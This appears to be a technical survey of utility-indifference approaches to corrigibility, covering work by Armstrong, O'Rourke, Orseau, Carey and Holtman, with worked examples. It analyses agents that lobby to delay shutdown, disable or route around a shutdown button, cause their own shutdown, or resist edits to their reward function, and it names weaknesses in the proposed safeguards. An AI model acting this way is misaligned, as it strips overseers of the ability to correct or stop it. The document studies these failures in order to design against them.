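Effective disbelief leaves an agent's original goal in place, but operators may want to replace it. In a seamless transition, the agent maximises one reward function, R, until time t and another, R′, afterwards. Before t, it should plan for the long term as if R would last, neither resisting the change nor preparing for it. Shutdown is a special case in which R is the normal goal and R′ is the shutdown goal.

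### Why an agent would steer its own learning

The method grew out of Armstrong's 2015 paper on agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent has some values while it learns others, so it may manipulate the learning process to get the values it now prefers. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. In his example, an agent is evenly split between thinking it should bake cakes and thinking it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and causes the deaths, which are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by its divided values. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake or causing three deaths. By its present values these are worth 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 1, so it doesn't ask.

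The agent mistakenly judges its future actions by its present values. If it judges them by the values it will hold at the time, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it asks. But this correction isn't enough, because if the agent already knows that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it deliberately avoids asking.

Armstrong therefore added a condition that, given any fact, no action may change the probability the agent expects to assign to any utility function being correct. The condition must hold given any fact because the agent could otherwise still have a reason to avoid learning which function is correct. Suppose it can produce three of one option, cake or death, but only one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. It also expects its programmers to say that the harder option is correct. Cake and death each keep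 a probability of one half, but hearing the programmers' answer would lower the agent's expected utility from 1.5 to 1, so it avoids the conversation. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets the condition, thought the condition might be too strong to be useful, and turned to compensation instead.

### Armstrong's compensation and its bad gambles

In this design, the agent maximises u until a signal tells it to switch to v. As in his 2010 design, a chance event almost always lets the signal through (u→v) but very rarely blocks it, here for good (u→u). If the switch happens, the agent's utility becomes

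U = v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

plus a constant left over from any earlier switches. The second term removes what the agent expects to gain from v. The third gives it what it would have expected from u if the chance event had blocked the signal. Blocking must remain possible, because otherwise the third term is an average over cases that cannot occur. This is one reason why Armstrong had recommended a quantum measurement in 2010.

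Before the switch, the agent chooses the action with the highest E(u | u→u). It is indifferent to whether it will become a v-maximiser or a w-maximiser, and to any action that affects only v. It also ignores the switch when scheduling work. Suppose a job is worth 5 under u today and 6 next month, and the switch is due next week. The agent puts the job off, although by next month it will be maximising v and won't do it.

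Soares and colleagues wrote that Armstrong's version avoids the failure to preserve shutdown behaviour but leads to bad gambles. The claim about shutdown is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's own paper, where a footnote lists among the open issues that the agent might not preserve the machinery that updates its values, or might create sub-agents without it. He suggests a small tweak may fix this but doesn't supply one. His formula also reproduces the failure in the construction example. When the chance event blocks the signal, the safe software is still worth 99.99 and the unsafe software 100, so the agent leaves out the safe halt.

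Armstrong's version does avoid managing the news. A commenter on the forum post *double indifference is better indifference* devised a test of this. An agent builds a sub-agent and then goes to sleep. The sub-agent receives between 1 and 10 units of material with equal probability and makes that many paperclips, for an average of 5.5. One plan is for the sub-agent to press the button that changes the original agent's goal whenever it receives 5 units or fewer. If the compensation is based on cases without a press, this plan scores 8, the average of 6 to 10. If it is based on cases where the signal fails after a press, the agent is credited with only 3 after a press, the average of 1 to 5, so the plan scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, which is no better than leaving the button alone.

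The agent takes bad gambles because it evaluates a button press as if the signal will fail, which almost never happens. Suppose the signal fails once in a billion presses, and the agent owns materials worth 100 under u. Somebody offers a bet that gives the agent 1 if the operators press the button and the signal fails, and takes everything it owns if they press and the signal gets through. Under the formula, a press is now worth 101 and no press is worth 100, so the agent accepts the bet and then has a reason to get the button pressed, even though it will then almost certainly lose everything. This defect may not be limited to Armstrong's formula. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a later forum post, claims that no agent can robustly combine even a weak form of indifference to shutdown with sensible bets between actions that leave the probability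 of shutdown unchanged.

### The 2017 correction term

Armstrong and O'Rourke's correction term doesn't need the chance event:

C(R, R′, h) = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π_A, h)

Here h is the history just after the switch. V*(R, h) is the reward the agent could expect under R if it followed the best policy for R from then on. V(R′, π_A, h) is the reward it expects under R′ from the policy it will actually follow, π_A. The agent receives C once, immediately after the switch, and maximises the expected value of R′ + C.

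Theorem 17 of Armstrong and O'Rourke states that this agent acts optimally for R up to time t and optimally for R′ afterwards. The second half is easy to prove. Once the agent has received C, no later action can change that amount, so only R′ affects its choices.

For the first half, take any history h_m before the switch. The agent's expected score is

V(R′, π_A, h_m) + E[V*(R, h)] − E[V(R′, π_A, h)]

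where E averages over the histories the agent might reach just after the switch. What the agent expects from R′ now must equal the average of what it will expect from R′ then. The two R′ terms therefore cancel, leaving

E[V*(R, h)]

This is what the agent would earn under R if it followed its present policy until the switch and the best policy for R afterwards. The agent maximises it by acting optimally for R from the start. The concert robot, for instance, stops giving everyone wristbands, because C cancels whatever it would gain from serving more drinks later.

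### When a button triggers the switch

The theorem fixes the time t in advance, so the agent cannot affect whether or when the switch happens. With a shutdown button, the time depends on events that the agent can influence. The proof extends to this case if the designer evaluates C on the history just after the press. The agent's expected score after a press is then V*(R, h), which is what it could have earned by continuing with R. Regardless of whether or when the button is pressed, the agent's total is what it would earn under R by following its policy until the press and the best policy for R afterwards. A policy that is optimal for R still maximises that total.

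The 2015 correction term, f, credits the agent with the average value of the cases in which nobody pressed the button. The 2017 term is calculated from what has actually happened. In the coin example, heads is worth 10 and tails 0. Suppose the agent builds the arm that presses the button on tails. After a press, the history h includes tails, so V*(R, h) is 0, whereas f would have credited the agent with 10. Building the arm is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching the coin, so the agent gains nothing by building it.

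The agent can still have a reason to influence the button, because V*(R, h) is calculated as if the agent would keep pursuing R after a press. If the model predicts that the operators would cut the power in that case, a press is worth less than no press, and the agent has a reason to prevent it. If it predicts that they would assume the press had worked and stop watching, the agent has a reason to cause one. The agent also misjudges bets on its own behaviour. For example, it would sign a contract to deliver paperclips after the switch, with a heavy penalty for failure, because V*(R, h) is calculated as if it will still be making them.

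The 2017 compensation term also gives the agent no reason to keep its machinery stoppable. Until the button is pressed, the agent maximises R as if R will never be replaced, so it leaves out the safe halt to save 0.01 in reward.

### When only the policy changes

The same kind of correction applies when someone changes the agent's policy rather than its reward function, for example by interrupting the agent. Orseau and Armstrong worked out this case in 2016 for two standard learning algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning. Both algorithms keep an estimate, Q, of how much reward will follow from each action in each state, and update it as the agent learns.

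Suppose a robot is about to take an action with an estimated value of 10 when its operators force it to take one with an estimated value of 2. Sarsa revises its estimate for the previous step using the action the robot actually took. It therefore marks that step down, and the robot may learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. The correction is

C = αγ[Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)]

where s is the state in which the operators intervene, a is the intended action, a′ is the forced one, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount on future reward. With α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, C is 3.6, exactly the amount the interruption took off. Q-learning needs no correction, because it always uses the best available next action, whichever one the robot takes.

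### Why the correction is unstable

Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that their arrangement isn't stable, because an agent that deleted C would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They don't derive this, but the proof of Theorem 17 shows that the instability arises because the agent's expected score before the switch, E[V*(R, h)], doesn't depend on anything the agent will do afterwards.

Suppose that before time t the agent can rewrite itself so that it keeps maximising R after the switch, and that this would lower its expected reward under R′ from 50 to 10. V(R′, π_A, h) falls by 40, so C rises by 40 and the total stays the same. The agent is therefore indifferent to the change, and even a slight advantage under R would decide whether it makes it. The 2015 design has the same defect.

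Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of R′, for some small positive number ε:

C_ε = V*(R, h) − (1 − ε)V(R′, π_A, h)

The R′ terms no longer cancel completely, and the expected score before the switch becomes

E[V*(R, h)] + εV(R′, π_A, h_m)

With ε at 0.01, the agent now loses 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 by making the rewrite, so it does so only if it gains more than 0.4 under R.

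The repair also helps with other machinery. Suppose the construction agent knows that it will switch to the shutdown goal at time t, and that the shutdown goal gives 0 if the machines halt and −1,000,000 if they don't. With ε at one in a million, the safe software scores 99.99 and the unsafe software scores 100 − 1 = 99, so the agent includes the safe halt.

The repair also brings back the incentive to prepare for R′. The agent will give up 1 unit of R whenever that gains it more than 1/ε units of R′. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the agent would probably still behave as Theorem 17 describes, and it does if every departure from the best policy for R loses more R than ε times the R′ it gains. But under that condition the agent also won't give up any R to halt safely. Whenever the repair does more than break a tie, the agent no longer maximises R alone, and the first half of the theorem fails.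 In effect, ε sets how much effort the agent should put into staying stoppable, which the 2015 desiderata left open.

If a button triggers the switch, the repair also gives the agent an incentive to influence the button. A press adds ε times the expected value of R′ to the agent's score, so the agent gains by causing a press if that value is positive and by preventing one if it is negative. A smaller ε weakens this incentive but does not remove it. Holtman later examined a partial correction of the same kind.

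Another weakness is that the agent calculates its own compensation. *double indifference is better indifference* points out that an agent expecting its goal to change can gain by distorting its predictions to overestimate what the old goal would have yielded and underestimate what the new one will. It can't distort them far, because it will need the same predictions to make decisions later. The post proposes calculating the compensation with the estimator the agent had before it altered anything. This problem doesn't arise in Theorem 17, because Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows and uses the true model of the world.

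### Going around the button

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tested a naive form of indifference in a small game. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing exactly what it is, and treats the person's instructions as evidence about it. Earlier theorems had shown that such a machine benefits the person on average, even when it disobeys them, if its beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey gave the machine a 10% chance of having a sign error in its reward function.

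In half of those cases, the error leads the machine to take a route on which the person loses 50. This happens in 5% of games and lowers the person's average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person's average can be positive only if shutdown works. Carey hard-coded the machine to shut down when told to, but only in the state where the button is. If the machine can't avoid that state, the person can order a safe action first, then order a shutdown if the machine disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9.

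Carey then let the machine go around the button, and set its reward for shutting down equal to the reward it would expect on reaching the button. If the detour slightly lowers the machine's reward, it goes to the button and shuts down on command, and the person can again average 0.9. If the detour slightly raises its reward, perhaps because it can reuse the button's hardware, a machine with the error takes the detour, and no strategy gives the person a positive average. He notes that the same reasoning applies to a machine that removes the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown.

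The 2015 correction, Armstrong's version and the 2017 term (when a button triggers the switch) share this problem with the naive version. Each makes the agent pursue its current goal as if the change of goal did not matter. If the detour is worth 100.01 under that goal and the route past the button is worth 100, an agent using any of them takes the detour. The (1 − ε) version can outweigh the extra 0.01, but only by giving the agent a positive reason to be shut down. The causal counterfactual, which bases the reward on stand-in events, avoids this particular problem because it assumes that the agent cannot influence how likely those events are.

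Carey also considers compensating the machine on shutdown with the utility it would have expected from avoiding shutdown, including by taking detours. The machine is then exactly indifferent between being shut down and avoiding it, so its utility function often doesn't determine what it does. A designer could have it defer to the person whenever options tie. But options would tie whenever its actions could change the probability of shutdown, so it would defer in all those cases and lose the autonomy it was built for. Carey leaves the problem unresolved.

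### Indifference and assistance

Armstrong accepted in 2015 that a designer would have to combine indifference with more active measures. One possibility was to add a preference for learning new values. This would upset the balance between the old goal and the new one, but he expected designers to be able to estimate the effect precisely.

Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise distinguish indifference from corrigibility. They describe a corrigible agent as one that actively assists people who are guiding it towards better rewards, whereas their agents are only indifferent at key moments. Soares and colleagues had asked that a corrigible agent tend to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least tell its programmers it is broken, but an indifferent agent gains nothing by doing either.

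## Holtman's correction term and the incentive to cause a button press

Theorem 17 covers a change of goals at a fixed time. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, worked out a very similar correction for a change that people trigger with a button. He presented it as a safety layer that designers can add to any utility-maximising agent, however capable. He claimed that the resulting agent meets all five of the 2015 desiderata and a sixth of his own, about keeping the equipment needed for shutdown in working order.

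The paper was Holtman's first on AI safety. In *New paper*, the forum post announcing it, he said he had a doctorate in software design and had also been an experimental physicist, a standards negotiator and a systems architect. He had left his job for a sabbatical and was living on his savings.

Holtman developed a simulator, a mathematical model and a set of proofs side by side, and used each to find mistakes in the others. He published the simulator's code and suggested that someone else rewrite it from scratch as a further check. In April 2020 he revised the paper, replacing utility functions with reward functions, which score one time step at a time.

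### The car factory

In Holtman's running example, an agent manages a car factory for 25 time steps and can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars in each step. People prefer petrol cars at first, but they gradually discover the disadvantages and press a button to stop production at the end of step 6. The agent's reward for each petrol car is 2 before the press and −2 after it, while the reward for each electric car is always 1. Holtman suggests reading the press as a new law against selling petrol cars, and the rewards as profit margins. The agent discounts future rewards by 10% per step.

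The agent can also lobby, which in Holtman's papers means spending resources to influence when or whether people correct it. If it builds nine petrol cars instead of ten, it can use the freed capacity to make the button press come earlier or later. A parameter called lobbying power sets how many time steps one such action moves the press. This parameter represents the agent's intelligence, any loopholes in the rules against lobbying that its designers wrote into the normal goal, and people's ability to resist.

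The simulated agent has an exact copy of the toy world's physics and doesn't learn. It therefore predicts everything perfectly, including the button press, and it always finds the best plan. When several actions tie for best, the simulator reports all of them, which shows where the agent is indifferent.

Without a correction, the agent meets the first desideratum by obeying the button, but violates the second by lobbying for a later press at every lobbying power Holtman tried, from 0.1 to 5. At a power of 0.1, it lobbies once, in step 6. It builds one fewer petrol car, worth 2, and pushes the press into the next step, where it builds petrol cars worth 20 instead of electric cars worth 10. At a power of 5, lobbying in one step out of five is enough to put off the press for the rest of the factory's life.

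Changing the reward for an electric car after the press can stop the lobbying. With lobbying power at 0.6, the agent lobbies for a later press if this reward is 0.5, 1 or 1.5, and for an earlier one if it is 2.5, 3 or 3.5. It doesn't lobby if the reward is 2, because an electric car after the press is then worth as much as a petrol car before it. These results reproduce the first two theorems of the 2015 paper.

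The designers would have to find the right number before they start the agent. If they chose it only when they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to lobby them about it. Holtman credits Armstrong with the solution of having the agent itself calculate the balancing number at the moment of the press.

### The correction term

Holtman's agent receives the normal reward, R′_N, until people press the button, and the shutdown reward, R_S, afterwards. (R′_N is R_N plus an optional penalty that serves his sixth desideratum. Without the penalty the two are the same.) In the first step after the press, the agent also receives a correction:

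f_c = V(R′_N, R′_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x)

Here x is the state of the world just after the press, including a complete record of what happened before. The function V gives the total discounted reward from x onwards. Its first argument is the reward function used for scoring, and its second describes an agent that starts from x with a given reward function. The first term is therefore the reward that an agent with the normal goal would earn from x onwards, scored by the normal goal. It compensates the agent for what it loses through the press. The second term uses the shutdown goal instead, both for the agent and for the scoring. Subtracting it means the agent gains nothing by reaching the shutdown goal sooner.

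In the car factory, 19 steps remain after the button press. Under the normal goal, making ten petrol cars per step would earn the agent 20 per step, or about 173 in total after discounting. Under the shutdown goal, making ten electric cars per step earns it 10 per step, or about 86.5 in total. The correction term adds the difference, also about 86.5, so the agent's total after the press is about 173, the amount it would have earned if nobody had pressed the button.

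The same holds whenever the press comes, so an agent that lobbies gains nothing and loses the cars it could have built instead. In the simulations, the agent with f_c does not lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power Holtman reports. It builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars after that.

The agent does this while knowing exactly when the press will come. Holtman sometimes describes it as deciding as if nobody will ever press the button, but he warns that this is only an approximation, because the prediction is part of the calculation and affects the agent's choices in some unusual cases. In the discussion under his announcement, he pointed out that, as a side effect, an agent that notices people may be planning a press has no reason to investigate their motives, because the correction makes that knowledge useless for increasing its reward.

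Holtman proves that after a press, the agent acts exactly like one that has only the shutdown goal, because f_c depends only on x and so adds the same amount to every option. This result extends Theorem 3 of the 2015 paper to many time steps. Holtman also proves that the agent acts exactly like one that has only the goal R′_N before a press. To prove this, Holtman expands the agent's expected reward one step at a time and stops wherever a press has just happened. The shutdown terms cancel there, as they did in the 2015 and 2017 proofs, and leave V(R′_N, R′_N x), so every part of the expansion matches that of an agent with the goal R′_N. A fixed rule for breaking ties ensures that both agents pick the same action. The proofs assume that the agent keeps its reward function, and that neither the rewards nor the physics of the world depend on which reward function it holds.

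Holtman's correction has the same two parts as C, the term in Armstrong and O'Rourke's 2017 paper, although Holtman's references don't include that paper. The one difference is that Armstrong and O'Rourke subtract the value the agent expects from the policy it will actually follow, whereas Holtman subtracts the value a maximiser of the shutdown goal would get. This difference matters once the agent can change its own reward function.

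### Simulating the 2015 term

Holtman also ran the 2015 correction term in the car factory, mainly to check that his simulator reproduced the failures that Soares and colleagues had predicted. He had to interpret the term, because their model has one action before the press and his has many. He treated their single action as the last one before the press, so the calculation starts one step before the press.

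The first part of the 2015 term is the normal reward the agent would expect given that nobody presses the button. In the car factory, the agent knows that a press is coming in the next step. To average over the cases without a press, it would have to divide by their probability, which is zero, so this part of the term is undefined. The simulator sets it to zero, and the agent lobbies for a later press. Holtman admits that this value is arbitrary and says that no other constant would balance the two goals either. The problem doesn't show up in the three-step examples of 2015 because none of them includes a certain press.

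Holtman then tried dropping both conditions, so that the term compares what the agent would expect from the two goals whether or not anyone presses the button. This version works at low lobbying power. At higher power, the agent lobbies for an *earlier* press, because starting one step back counts the last action a second time. If the agent spent that step lobbying, it also built nine petrol cars, which are worth 18 under the normal goal and −18 under the shutdown goal. The subtraction gives 18 − (−18) = 36, a bonus unrelated to what the agent loses through the press.

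The agent receives this bonus when people press the button, and discounting makes it worth more if it comes sooner. Taken alone, a bonus of 36 is worth 3.6 more if it arrives one step earlier. The agent loses 2 for each lobbying action, so it gains by lobbying if one action makes the press happen a whole step earlier, but not if this takes two actions. The table shows that the simulated agent behaves this way.

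| Lobbying power | No correction | 2015 term | 2015 term without conditions | f_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Delays the press | Delays the press | Doesn't lobby | Doesn't lobby |
| 0.5 | Delays the press | Delays the press | Doesn't lobby | Doesn't lobby |
| 1 | Delays the press | Delays the press | Hastens the press | Doesn't lobby |
| 2 | Delays the press | Delays the press | Hastens the press | Doesn't lobby |
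| 5 | Delays the press | Delays the press | Hastens the press | Doesn't lobby |

Holtman's term avoids both problems because its calculation starts from the state just after the press. It doesn't require a counterfactual in which the press failed to happen, and it doesn't count any action twice.

### The coin and the arm recalculated

Starting from that state also removes the agent's reason to manage the news. The 2015 agent valued the arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails at 10, and watching the coin at 5. Holtman's agent calculates its compensation after the coin has landed, as under the 2017 term. Tails is therefore worth 0 with or without the arm, and both options are worth 5.

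In the reverse case, where somebody else has set up an arm that presses the button on heads, the 2015 agent removes the arm. Under f_c, a press after heads brings compensation of 10, so the agent still averages 5 with the arm in place and gains nothing by removing it.

The agent now prefers watching to using an arm that takes any resources. If the arm takes none, the two options score equally, and the correction gives the agent no reason to choose either.

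Holtman tested a version of this in the car factory, with lobbying turned off. In step 3, the agent can gamble instead of building 10 petrol cars. To gamble, it first builds a little arm, which costs nothing. If it wins, it builds 20 petrol cars in that step. If it loses, it builds none, and the arm presses the button.

| Chance of winning | No correction | 2015 term | f_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Declines | Gambles | Declines |
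| 0.4 | Declines | Gambles | Declines |
| 0.5 | Declines | Gambles | Indifferent |
| 0.6 | Declines | Gambles | Gambles |
| 0.7 | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |

The 2015 agent gambles at all the odds tested, even when it will probably lose, because its compensation after a loss is based on the cases in which it wins. Holtman's agent decides based only on the odds. Ten petrol cars are worth 20, and the gamble is worth 40 times the chance of winning, so the gamble breaks even when that chance is 0.5. An agent with the normal goal and no button would gamble at the same odds.

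The agent without a correction is more cautious. If it loses, it also has to build electric cars instead of petrol cars in steps 4 to 6, which lowers its utility by about 24 after discounting. It therefore takes the gamble only if the chance of winning is above about 0.69. At 0.6, the correction makes the agent *more* likely to cause a press, because f_c removes the loss from an early press that leads the uncorrected agent to decline.

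Holtman counts the results from 0.5 upwards as a failure of the third desideratum, which forbids an incentive to cause a press in any way. This is a little strict at 0.5, where the agent is only indifferent. At 0.6 and above, it prefers an action that includes building a machine to press its own button. It prefers that action because it also includes a good bet, not because it values the press, which makes the failure milder than managing the news. But the operators still have an agent that will shut itself down four times in ten for reasons unrelated to their decisions.

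The agent maximizes only its average output, which is part of the problem. Holtman notes that such an agent would risk its entire car production on a 25.0001% chance of quadrupling it, and he suggests that designers could add a discount for unpredictable results. The agent would then decline more gambles, but it would still not take the arm into account.

Holtman's remedy for the arm is to make building it use up resources and to leave the agent another way to gamble. If the arm uses up materials worth one petrol car, gambling with it is worth 2 less than gambling without it, so the agent doesn't build it. The remedy fails if the arm produces enough value to make up for the resources it uses.

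### Making the button costly to press or disable

In another simulation, a 1% gain in one step's production is enough to make the agent press or disable the button. In step 3, the agent can press the button itself or disable it permanently while it builds cars. Either action multiplies that step's production by a factor, P_f. If P_f is 0.98 or 0.99, the agent leaves the button alone. If P_f is 1, it is indifferent between leaving the button alone, pressing it and disabling it. If P_f is 1.01 or 1.02, it always presses or disables the button and is indifferent between the two.

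At 1.01, the agent gains 0.2, a tenth of what it earns from one petrol car. That is enough for it to disable the button, after which it builds petrol cars for the rest of the simulation and people can no longer stop it. Carey had found the same weakness in his game, where a machine bypassed its shutdown button as soon as doing so brought a slight gain.

The correction makes the agent neutral about the button, so any small side effect of pressing or disabling it decides what the agent does. Holtman proposes building the agent and the button so that P_f is always below 1, which he thinks is "typically not very difficult". If pressing or disabling the button takes a lot of physical resources, the agent will prefer to use them to make cars.

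He considers silent disabling the more dangerous of the two, and his example of a safe design focuses on it. In this design, people at a remote operations centre regularly send the agent a message permitting it to keep using its normal goal. The centre signs each message with a private key that the agent doesn't know. A process in the agent's computing core checks for the messages and treats their absence as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to fake the messages, either by breaking the encryption or by attacking the centre to steal the key. Both would take a great deal of resources if the centre has good physical, digital and institutional security.

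This protects the second desideratum better than the third. The agent would find it hard to forge a message, but anything that blocks the messages counts as a press, and blocking is usually much easier than forging. Holtman's additional measure, a safety zone around the computing core and the receiver, would help. The normal goal would include a negative reward as soon as any object enters the zone. He acknowledges that the agent might find loopholes in the zone's definition.

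The safety zone is a penalty of the kind that Soares and colleagues warned against. Their objection applies less strongly to Holtman's penalties because f_c has already removed the agent's main reason to interfere with the button. The penalties don't have to outweigh that incentive, so in the simplest cases tiny ones are enough to break a tie.

The agent can still have other reasons to damage the button, however. It looks for the plan that scores highest under the normal goal, and that plan may damage the button as a by-product, as when the AI in Armstrong's 2015 paper dismantles the wiring for raw materials. To rule this out, designers would have to make the damage lower the agent's score by more than any such plan could raise it, including plans they haven't thought of.

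A commenter on Holtman's announcement compared f_c to penalties for too much impact on the world and doubted that such corrections would scale. The commenter listed three hurdles: making sure the penalty misses nothing, trading it off against performance, and training an agent to behave as the penalty requires. The first two apply more to the safety zone than to f_c, which is sized automatically and needs no list of forbidden actions. The third applies to the whole construction, because Holtman assumes that designers can give the agent exactly the reward function they write down. Holtman replied that he would rather add the correction to a finished agent than rely on training to produce it, but he didn't know whether or how this could work for a neural network.

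### What the proofs establish about desiderata 2 and 3

Holtman states the first and fifth desiderata as formulas and proves them under his assumptions. He does not do this for the second and third, and refers instead to the simulation with P_f and to the design measures, which he says can ensure "with a high likelihood" that the agent satisfies these two desiderata. He also assumes that the normal goal contains no explicit incentive concerning the button.

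The proof of the fifth desideratum does support a more limited result. Before a press, the agent chooses the same actions as an agent that has only the goal R′_N. So if interfering with the button, or with the people who may press it, would always leave an R′_N agent worse off, the corrected agent won't do it. This explains why greater lobbying power makes no difference in the car factory, where lobbying means making one fewer car and doesn't benefit an agent with the normal goal. For any other setting, someone has to show that the condition holds, because f_c can't guarantee it.

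As with the 2017 term, the condition can fail even if the normal goal does not mention the button. In Holtman's example, people do nothing more after pressing the button. Suppose instead that they would close the factory for good if they saw it build another petrol car after the press. An agent with the normal goal would then build electric cars to keep the factory open, and switch back to petrol only in the last step. The first term of f_c would fall from about 173 to about 88, and the correction from 86.5 to 1.5. The agent would get almost no compensation for a press, so it would have nearly as much reason to delay it as an agent with no correction.

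This example is consistent with the proofs. The agent still acts exactly like one that has only the normal goal, which in this case would also lobby. Holtman adds in the 2020 revision that the desiderata sometimes cover less than one would like, and cites a case from his next paper in which an agent that provably meets all six still does some "lobbying for other reasons".

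## Whether the agent preserves its own shutdown rule

The proofs about f_c assume that the agent still has its original reward function when people press the button. The 2015 design gave the agent no reason to preserve the shutdown rule in that function. Holtman claims to have solved this problem, partly by changing the model of the agent.

### A reward function inside the world

Many mathematical models of agents treat the reward function as fixed by definition, so nothing that happens in the modelled world can alter it, and the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman calls such a reward function "Platonic". Soares and colleagues used a model of this kind, and Holtman attributes part of their negative result to that choice.

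In his own model, the reward function is part of the world, like a file on a disk. He writes a state of the world as rx, where r is the reward function the agent currently holds and x is everything else. The state one step later is sy. If something has changed the agent's reward function in between, s differs from r. In state rx, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ p(rx, a, sy) × [r(rx, sy) + γV(r, sy)]

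The sum runs over all possible next states, p is the probability of each, and γ is the discount on future reward. The value V is

V(r_c, rx) = Σ p(rx, π*(rx), sy) × [r_c(rx, sy) + γV(r_c, sy)]

where π*(rx) is the action an agent holding r would take. A successor agent acts on whatever function it holds by then, but the present agent scores those actions by r_c, the function it holds now.

Holtman credits this way of evaluating successors to earlier work at the Australian National University. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent that can rewrite themselves. Its example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score.

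- A "hedonistic" agent scores the future by whatever function it will hold then, so it types in the new function and no longer needs to win.
- An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present function but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now. It therefore sees no difference between rewriting itself and not doing so, and may damage itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent also uses its present function, but correctly predicts how a rewritten version would act. It leaves its function alone because the new version would play worse chess.

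Everitt and colleagues prove that whatever policies a realistic agent later adopts, the actions it actually takes remain optimal by its original utility function. Designers therefore don't have to punish self-modification, and the agent remains free to make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. The drawback is that the agent will also resist designers who want to correct a mistake in its utility function. Holtman makes use of this resistance by including the rule for switching to the shutdown goal in the function the agent protects, which gives the agent a reason to protect that rule too.

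The Platonic model explains only part of the 2015 failure. An agent designed as if nothing could change it, then placed in a world where it can rewrite itself, might well be ignorant in the sense above. But the agent in the 2015 argument foresees the harm its choices will do under the shutdown goal. It ignores this harm because the correction term compensates for it. Moving the reward function into the world does not remove that compensation, but it lets a designer distinguish what the actual successor will do from what a true shutdown-maximiser would do in the same situation, and f_c depends on that distinction.

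### Why an altered shutdown goal scores lower

Suppose the agent in the car factory can rewrite its shutdown goal before the button press so that a petrol car is worth 1.5 after the press instead of −2. An electric car is still worth 1, so the rewritten agent would make petrol cars after the press.

The original agent scores this plan by its original function. Making ten petrol cars in each of the 19 remaining steps scores about −173 after discounting, while making electric cars would have scored 86.5. The correction f_c is 86.5 in both cases, because it subtracts what an agent with the original shutdown goal would earn from that point, regardless of what the actual successor does. The rewrite therefore lowers the total after the press from 173 to −86.5.

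The correction term C from the 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rourke instead subtracts what the agent's own policy will earn. Applied to the same rewrite, C rises by exactly as much as the agent loses:

| Correction | Shutdown goal | Earned under R_S | Correction paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_c | Original | 86.5 | 86.5 | 173 |
| f_c | Altered | −173 | 86.5 | −86.5 |
| C | Original | 86.5 | 86.5 | 173 |
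| C | Altered | −173 | 346 | 173 |

Holtman simulated rewrites of this kind, letting the agent change one number in its reward function in step 3 without losing any production. If the new value for petrol cars after the press is 0.5, the agent is indifferent, because it would still make electric cars. If the value is 1 or more, the agent refuses the change. It also refuses to raise the value of electric cars before the press to 2 or more, since its successor might then make them too early. In general, the agent refuses changes that would lead to actions that its present function rates as worse, and is indifferent to the others.

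The formulas also show how much the agent will give up to keep its shutdown goal. If rewriting the goal would bring a side benefit, the agent weighs that benefit against the loss it would suffer after a press, after multiplying the loss by the probability of the press and discounting it for the delay. In the factory, where the press is certain, the loss of 259.5 is worth about 170 at step 3, or 85 petrol cars. If the chance of a press were one in a thousand, the loss would be worth only 0.17, and the agent would rewrite its shutdown goal for a 1% increase in one step's production, which is worth 0.2.

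This improves on the 2015 design, in which any benefit under the normal goal outweighed any harm under the shutdown goal. But the protection is weakest in an agent that expects its operators never to press the button. The designers could strengthen the protection by multiplying all the rewards in R_S by a large number. The agent would remain indifferent to a press, because f_c would subtract the larger value, but it would lose more if its shutdown goal were altered.

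The agent has a reason to block any process that would change its reward function, and in Holtman's model, people are physical processes like any other. If programmers discover a mistake in the shutdown goal R_S after they start the agent and try to edit it directly, the agent therefore also has a reason to stop them.

### What the equivalence proofs require

Holtman proves that the agent acts like one with only R′_N before the button is pressed, and like one with only R_S afterward. The proofs depend on three constraints.

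**C1** requires that in every possible state x, an agent holding R, R′_N or R_S chooses an action that leaves its reward function unchanged. R is the complete reward function, including the button rule and f_c.

**C2** requires that the reward functions give the same values whichever of the three functions the agent holds. A function that counts cars satisfies this, as do all the functions in the car factory.

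**C3** requires the same indifference in the physical world, where an action must have the same consequences whichever of the three functions is stored in the agent's computer. People may react to the agent's actions but not to its code.

Finally, the set-up requires an agent choosing between equally good actions to pick one that leaves its reward function unchanged, if there is one. This prevents the function from drifting through a series of harmless changes. If there is still a tie, the agent must follow a fixed procedure, such as taking the shortest sequence of commands and then the first in alphabetical order. Without this, two agents with identical rankings could act differently, and the proofs are about agents taking exactly the same actions.

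C1 lets Holtman delete every future in which the reward function changes. C2 and C3 then let him substitute one function for another without changing the rewards or the probabilities. After these substitutions, the two agents are maximising the same formula.

An ordinary safety measure can violate C3. Suppose auditors regularly inspect the factory agent's code and close the factory if they find any function other than R. The real agent holds R and passes. But f_c is based on two imaginary agents, one holding R′_N and the other R_S, and the auditors would stop both before they made another car, so both terms of f_c would be zero. With no compensation for a press, the agent would again have a reason to delay it.

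### Whether C1 assumes the conclusion

The fourth desideratum requires successor agents to obey shutdown commands. C1 requires the agent never to choose an action that changes its reward function, which contains the shutdown rule. The equivalence proofs assume that the agent preserves this rule and show how it behaves as long as it does.

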